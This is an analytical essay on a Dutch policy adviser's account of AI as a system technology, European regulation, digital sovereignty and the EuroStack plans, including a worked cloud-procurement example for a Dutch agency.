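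Sheikh sees the same mistake in the West's surprise that India did not join the sanctions against Russia. Europeans assumed that a friendly democracy must see the war in Ukraine as they do, but he says many Indians regard the Western position as another case of colonial powers imposing their will. His argument applies the idea of "multiple modernities" from his 2016 book to foreign policy.

He also mentions that he and his students had worked on a Chinese philosopher's book about *Tianxia*, "all under heaven". The philosopher is probably Zhao Tingyang, the best-known modern advocate of the idea. Zhao argues that Western political thinkers start from separate states and then have to explain how these can get along, while the ancient Chinese concept starts from the world as one political whole, in which nobody is a foreigner. Critics suspect that such a whole would have China at its centre.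 In the interview Sheikh is interested in the author's question of why Chinese philosophy differs so much from Greek philosophy. When he was a student, he says, people thought that the West had philosophy and the East had religion. He doesn't recommend Tianxia as a way to govern the world or its technology.

### Do rules hold Europe back?

Sheikh has described the effect of regulation on European technology in three different ways. In the 2022 article, he writes that strict privacy standards hold back European cloud and AI companies. A year later he tells de Jong that innovation and the protection of values are "perfectly compatible", and that Europe's problem is the scale of its ambitions and its lack of strategy, planning and capital. In the slides for his 2025 lecture *De geopolitiek van digitalisering* ("The geopolitics of digitalisation"), he lists reasons why a European effort might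 fail. One of them, "Legislation prevents innovation", is in quotation marks. Below it, under the heading "serious limits", he lists political unity and "the fiscal task", which presumably means finding the money. The layout suggests that he does not take the complaint about legislation very seriously.

The answers are consistent if privacy law imposes a real but small cost. Suppose a European AI company has €1 billion to spend and uses €50 million to comply with the law, while an American rival has €20 billion. The law holds the company back, but even if Europe repealed it, the company would have only a twentieth of its rival's budget.

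At the end of March 2023, shortly before the interview, Italy's privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data. So the rules and the technology were compatible, although a small company might not have survived a month without customers.

This reconciliation has two weak points. First, some rules block access to data entirely. If a Chinese company can train a system on millions of medical records and a European one may not, a larger budget will not close the gap. Second, the causes overlap. The rules may deter investors, and European companies remain small partly because national authorities apply common rules differently. Sheikh could count this uneven application as a lack of political unity, but then his serious limit is partly a problem with legislation.

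His emphasis shifted, perhaps because the debate had. The 2025 slides also quote the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, who warned in Paris that "excess regulation" could kill the AI industry. By then, complaints about European rules came from Americans demanding change as well as from worried Europeans. In late 2025, the Dutch government took much the same position as Sheikh when it endorsed advice to keep the EU's digital rules while stimulating European industry.

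### Hype and expert advice

In October 2023 Sheikh gave a public lecture in Dutch at the University of Twente. The university announced that he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios" and discuss how people can integrate AI into their lives meaningfully. Its examples of wild stories were that computers will take a quarter of all jobs and that AI may be "self-aware". It also asked how useful the six-month pause called for by Elon Musk and others would be. KIVI, the engineers' society that helped organise the evening, published almost the same text on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. These are the organisers' words, but they match the task that the council called demystification.

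Sheikh has since become an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, which takes some of the alarming scenarios seriously. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, including the loss of human control, on which experts disagree widely. The British government's list of advisers, updated in July 2025, includes him as the Dutch member of the expert panel. Panel members advise the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the content and are supposed to promote the findings at home. They do not write the report, so its findings are not Sheikh's statements. He has also served on MSI-AI, a Council of Europe expert committee on generative AI and freedom of expression, and according to the WRR he advises the SIDN Fund, which finances internet projects.

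### The system-technology view in 2026

The best-known defence of a view like Sheikh's comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products, and adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on people and organisations changing how they work.

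Electricity shows why this takes so long. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half of the power in American factories. Owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine in the basement with one big electric motor, an example of Sheikh's horseless carriage. They gained more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. AI seems to be following a similar course in business. Eurostat found that only a fifth of EU companies with ten or more employees used it in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

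Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligent systems will escape human control. They argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it do, and that people can limit this through monitoring, audits and fail-safes even if the system is imperfect. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may develop AI.

The first argument against them is that AI is improving quickly. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has kept growing quickly. AI companies are also the first to use their own products, and their engineers already leave much of the programming to AI, without waiting for other organisations to reorganise. If this speeds up AI research, the slow adoption of AI in hospitals and factories is no guide to how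 capable it will be in five years. Research also needs computing power and experiments that take time, so the acceleration may be modest. The history of electricity can't show whether it will be, because power stations did not help to design later ones.

The warnings about loss of control are a harder problem for Sheikh's analogy. Most of the rules that made the car humane came after accidents had shown they were needed. That approach assumes that early accidents are survivable, that the product stays roughly the same while governments write the rules, and that it does not resist inspection. In May 2023 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the inventors of modern AI, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may be wrong, but it is difficult to dismiss their warning as science fiction.

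Slow adoption therefore supports Sheikh's view that society needs decades to absorb a technology like AI, but not the further assumption that society will have those decades. If it has less time, his advice to start making rules early becomes more urgent, and learning from accidents becomes much less attractive.

In June 2026 a Dutch parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development or regulate it more. Aerdts (2026) begins the reply by observing that AI is getting better step by step at more and more tasks. That is the expected pattern for a system technology, but the steps can follow one another very quickly. The council's five tasks help a government fit AI into society, but they don't include deciding when to stop its development.

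## From the Atlas to Eurostack: the case for European digital autonomy, 2024 to 2026

In *Atlas van de digitale wereld* ("Atlas of the Digital World"), Sheikh (2024) explains his layered model to general readers and uses it to assess how the Netherlands and the EU are doing. The 96-page book's political aim is clear from its subtitle, "Towards European digital sovereignty". He was blunter in newspaper interviews. He told NRC that "Silicon Valley is in your pocket", and Het Financieele Dagblad took its headline from his warning that Trump "can simply switch off our internet", which would bring everything to a standstill.

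Taken literally, the warning is too strong. Networks are the layer in which Europe depends least on American companies, so the cables and phone masts would keep working. But a hospital with a working connection could still be unable to open its patient records, because they are in an American cloud. Smaller cutoffs have already happened. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, recounts that judges lost access to electronic payments and other services when the United States imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Meyers also reports that in mid-2026 the American government prohibited the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, for fear of cyberattacks. American companies would lose one of their largest markets if the whole continent were shut off. They lose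 much less business from sanctions on a court or a ban on one product, so such measures are the more realistic danger.

### Security, prosperity and values

Sheikh also coordinated the council's report on the Dutch position in the world, Prins, Segers and colleagues' *Nederland in een fragmenterende wereldorde* (2024). The English edition, Mampuys, Prins and colleagues' *Navigating a Fragmenting World Order* (2025), describes fragmentation in three forms. There are more centres of power, states exercise power in more arenas, and their views of the world diverge. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, Dutch policymakers could assume that security, prosperity and values supported one another, since trade made the country richer and seemed to spread democracy. The council expects these interests to conflict more often.

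In *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*, an interview with the Dutch accreditation council (RvA), Sheikh gives examples of the drawbacks of autonomy. If the Netherlands buys fewer medicines from China, they become more expensive. To depend less on American technology, Europeans have to invest their own money, and the data centres they build may conflict with climate goals. He thinks Europe has neglected security and should now accept some of these drawbacks.

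He also regards technical standards as a form of power. A standard for smart cameras determines which data they store, and a company whose method becomes the standard has an advantage over rivals that must adapt. China openly aims to lead the international standards bodies. Sheikh thinks Europe is strong in this area because its countries have spent decades reconciling their different standards. That experience probably helps most with products that Europe also makes.

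*Rivaling World Powers and Democracy* (2025), Science & Cocktails' announcement of his Amsterdam talk on 17 June 2025, has a longer list of new means of power. It includes information warfare, access to resources, the disruption of supply chains, and technologies such as chips, AI and quantum technology. States even use people as weapons, by mobilising criminal networks and diasporas or by sending migrants to a rival's border, as Belarus did to Poland in 2021. Digital autonomy addresses only part of this list. A country that makes its own chips is safer from a chip embargo but no better protected against disinformation or a staged border crisis.

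### From a map to a programme

In his 2025 lecture on Eurostack, Sheikh divides thinking about digitalisation into three phases. People first saw economic opportunity and political freedom, then harm to society, and now they worry about sovereignty. The concern about harm remains in the third phase. A social network that harms teenagers does so whether its owner lives in California or Lyon, so European ownership alone is not a remedy.

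The slides attribute the new urgency to a "Trump shock". They quote a White House text that calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and report that Trump called EU fines on Apple, Alphabet and Meta a "form of taxation". These statements are mostly about European rules, not about cutting Europe off from American technology. They still matter for Sheikh's argument, because in 2022 he relied on regulation in the layers where Europe has few companies of its own, and regulation is a weaker substitute for capacity if a trading partner can demand its repeal. Burwell and Propp (2026) report in *Digital sovereignty* that in November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the removal of EU digital rules to a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs.

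Sheikh's slides also state that Europe imports 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure, which he calls bad but not hopeless. In 2022 he had declined to construct a single number of this kind. The figure covers both imported routers, which would keep working if relations with their maker's country broke down, and cloud services, which might not.

The figure also appears in the project's main report, Bria, Timmers and Gernone's *EuroStack* (2025), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned. Francesca Bria, an Italian expert on digital policy, coined the name in 2023. Sheikh was a contributing expert. The report cites his 2022 article for the stack model but reorders his layers, putting AI and data at the top and connected devices below the cloud. HiPEAC's *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control* describes a separate EuroStack foundation,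 led by the European technology industry and chaired by the economist Cristina Caffarra. The foundation's proposals go further than the report's and are not Sheikh's.

### Services, a fund and public contracts

Sheikh's slides name three tools. The first is a set of "high-impact digital services", which would show that European technology works. Bria and colleagues propose an open competition to find services that operate across borders, followed by trials in several places. In one of their examples, an imaginary user called Clara travels from Barcelona to a music festival in Berlin. She logs in to a transport app with a digital identity wallet and gets a discount on an e-scooter. A pharmacist checks her medical history through a European data exchange, and she pays in digital euros. The trip uses several layers, so a popular service of this kind would bring customers to European cloud and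 software companies.

Clara's phone is a weak point in the story. By the report's own figures, Microsoft, Apple and Google control over 90 per cent of the European market for operating systems, so her wallet would probably run on American software. Scooter hire is also already available in Berlin. The medical history is more promising because access to it depends on public health systems, which European governments can change.

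The European Sovereign Technology Fund would be far more expensive. Bria and colleagues want it to start with €10 billion and grow to €150 billion after five years and €300 billion after ten, with money from governments, public banks and private investors. It would first give growing companies "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return. It would also finance long-term work on quantum computers, chips and advanced AI. Public investors would take shares in critical companies, partly to prevent foreign takeovers like those of the British firms ARM and DeepMind.

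CEPS's *A bold proposal to build the ‘EuroStack’* (2025), written by contributors to the report, answers the objection that this costs too much by wrongly claiming that the American CHIPS Act spent €280 billion on a single layer. The law authorised about $280 billion in total, mostly for scientific research, with only about $53 billion for chips. The paper also argues that doing nothing would cost Europe far more, but gives no estimate.

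The plan looks more reasonable when compared with private spending. Its fund would provide €30 billion a year for the whole stack, about three-quarters of what the three large American cloud companies were already investing in Europe. That is not extravagant, and it may be too little for Europe to catch up everywhere. It is still very large by EU standards. Global Solutions Initiative's *Europe’s digital pivot* notes that the 2026 budget has €1 billion for the Digital Europe Programme.

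Open Future, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, questions the fund's breadth in its review *EuroStack*, since the fund is supposed to pay for everything from raw materials to public apps. Sheikh's 2022 article was more selective and proposed different policies for different layers. Tech Policy Press' *Can Europe build digital sovereignty while safeguarding its rights legacy?* considers energy the biggest constraint, because AI needs a lot of continuous power and European industry pays more for it than its competitors do.

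Public procurement needs less new money, because governments buy cloud services anyway. Under a "comply or explain" rule, an authority buys from European suppliers or explains why not. Bria and colleagues want half of public cloud spending to go to EU-based providers by 2030. They have the same target for processors in defence, public administration and critical infrastructure. The processor target looks unattainable while Europe depends on others for the most advanced chips.

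### A Dutch agency chooses a cloud provider

Suppose a Dutch agency needs cloud storage for the medical files of people who receive disability benefits. An American company with a data centre near Amsterdam bids €8 million. A Dutch-controlled joint venture that runs American software bids €9 million, and a European company that uses mostly open-source software bids €10 million. If all three meet the ordinary requirements and the agency chooses on price, the American company wins.

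EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) sets out a two-step test for bidders. The first step excludes any bidder whose ultimate parent company is outside Europe or that is under the decisive control of non-Europeans. In the second, the agency scores the remaining bids on open-source software, operation from within Europe, data protection, and how much of its research the company does in Europe.

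The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, gives each government activity an "assurance level" based on its risk, as Meyers explains. At the basic level, the provider has to store and process the data in the EU, and higher levels require more and more independence from other countries.

| Bid | Comply or explain | Industry group's test | Proposed EU law |
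|---|---|---|---|
| American company, €8 million | Allowed with a reason | Excluded | Basic level, perhaps higher |
| Joint venture, €9 million | Depends on what counts as European | Passes the first step, scores low on open source | Perhaps a higher level |
| European company, €10 million | Preferred | Passes, scores well | Any level, if no foreigner controls its software |

The cheapest bid carries two risks. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company stores in Amsterdam, and the American government could order the company to stop the service. American providers now sell "sovereign clouds" to meet these concerns, but Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, finds in *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) that they solve neither problem. If the agency alone holds the encryption key, the provider cannot hand over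 a readable copy of the files, but the American government could still order it to stop the service. The Dutch owners of the joint venture could ignore such an order, though they might soon stop receiving software updates.

The European company is not completely safe either. On 13 October 2026 the Amsterdam police seized a server of the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati from a local data centre at the request of the United States, which received a copy of the contents. The request went through the Dutch authorities, who could in principle have examined and refused it. The trade association Dutch Cloud Community (2026) objects that they seem to have complied without judicial review. With a European provider, the agency has the protection of European law, but that protection depends on someone checking such requests.

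The extra €2 million seems reasonable for files the agency needs to pay benefits. The American bid would be good enough for the agency's public website, which another company could host within days.

### Protectionism and the meaning of sovereignty

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement forbids discrimination against foreign bidders. The EuroStack Industry Initiative points to the agreement's exception for "essential security interests". That exception is a good defence of the first step in the group's test, which concerns who can give the provider orders, but a poor defence of awarding points for research in Europe, because a company can keep health records safe wherever its laboratories are. The research criterion and the group's complaint that public contracts pay for foreign competitors' innovation both belong to ordinary industrial policy.

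The Commission chose a narrower rule. Meyers reports the Commission's estimate that the proposed law would close 1 to 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU providers. The Belfer Center (2026) notes that the package's "Buy European" provisions are weaker than they might have been, to avoid more tension with the United States, so Europe's dependence on America seems to have limited the policy.

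Burwell and Propp observe that "sovereignty" has no clear definition, so people define it in whatever way supports their argument. Some governments want exclusive European control, and others want to manage risks together with trusted partners. Sheikh's terminology helps a little, because he treats sovereignty as the goal and strategic autonomy, the capabilities and control needed to decide on one's own future, as the means. On this view a country need not own every layer, and reliable suppliers in several countries may be enough, although the distinction does not settle how much control a country needs.

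In 2025 the European Commission introduced a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases. Buyers rate each service on eight objectives and use the ratings to calculate a sovereignty score. The score lets them compare offers, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give European ownership relative to, for example, open-source software.

### Can Europe catch up?

Sheikh gives three reasons for optimism in his slides. The first is a line from the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where there is danger, what saves us also grows. The others are that Europe has never really tried, and that Europeans have achieved greater ideals than this. Europe did try with Gaia-X, though on a much smaller scale. The greater ideals are presumably projects like the single market and the euro, to which Bria also compares Eurostack. Governments could create those by treaty, and shopkeepers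 in the euro countries had to accept the new coins, but nobody has to use a European cloud.

Customers also have a reason to stay with the American companies. Barkema, a professor in Utrecht, argues in *Geld en een open houding verlossen ons van Big Tech* ("Money and an open attitude will free us from Big Tech") that European providers cannot match them in ease of use, accessibility or functionality, and wants Europe to attract more foreign talent. Eurostack proposes guaranteed demand so that European providers can grow and improve their products. Meyers calls this a bet, because customers have to work with worse tools in the meantime. The bet is safer for a tax office than for an exporter, which could lose orders to foreign competitors that use better software.

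Meyers would rather have Europe build on its strengths, so that other countries need it too. Part of Sheikh's advice to the Netherlands is similar. He says it should cherish and strengthen its own assets, back its sense of urgency with attention and money, and take an active part in European digital projects so that it can help shape their agenda. According to its abstract, his keynote for the Digital Society Conference on 20 November 2025 would also show what the Netherlands in particular can contribute. ASML is the obvious example. As long as American chip companies cannot do without its machines, the dependence is mutual. But a valuable asset also attracts pressure, as the Dutch export restrictions of 2023 showed.

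He also recommends partnerships outside Europe. His examples include South Korea, which is developing its own foundation model (a large, general AI model) with domestic data, and Japan, which led the G7's Hiroshima process on safe AI. He also cites Australia for its online safety regulator and Canada for its early work with France on AI governance. Most of these examples concern rules rather than supply, and a shared code of practice would not replace a cloud service if it stopped. South Korea and Japan could help more directly by supplying memory chips and chipmaking materials. But both also rely on the United States for their defence, so they might hesitate to help Europe against American wishes.

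### What governments had done by late 2026

The EU had more plans than laws for digital autonomy. France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 that ended in a joint declaration. The Commission's June 2026 package contained two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, which the European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate. The cloud and AI law is meant to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Digital Government's *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026).

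Of Eurostack's three tools, procurement made the most progress. The Commission completed a €180 million purchase of sovereign cloud services, but Meyers compares this with agreements worth at least €10.8 billion between member states and the large American providers. No European company could meet the tender's strictest requirement, which excluded foreign-controlled hardware. The package also contained little new money for chips and AI, so it fell far short of a €300 billion fund.

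In February 2025 the Dutch government agreed in principle with Sheikh's council and endorsed its analysis of a fragmenting world order (IO+, *Netherlands must find a new position in crumbling world order*, 2025). In August 2026 two ministers received another report, in which the council argues for a different trade policy now that China and the United States use their economic power as a weapon (Holland High Tech, 2026).

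Its purchases changed more slowly. The tax authority hired an American company, Fast Enterprises, to build a new system for value-added tax, which brings in about €80 billion a year. The software is closed-source, so the authority will depend on the supplier for changes. Computable's *Digitale soevereiniteit blijft loze belofte* (2026) ("Digital sovereignty remains an empty promise") criticises the government for not intervening. By May 2026 the company's staff had been working in the authority's Utrecht office for some time, and changing supplier would have caused delay and extra cost. Under a rule such as comply or explain, officials would have had to consider the dependence on the supplier before signing the contract.
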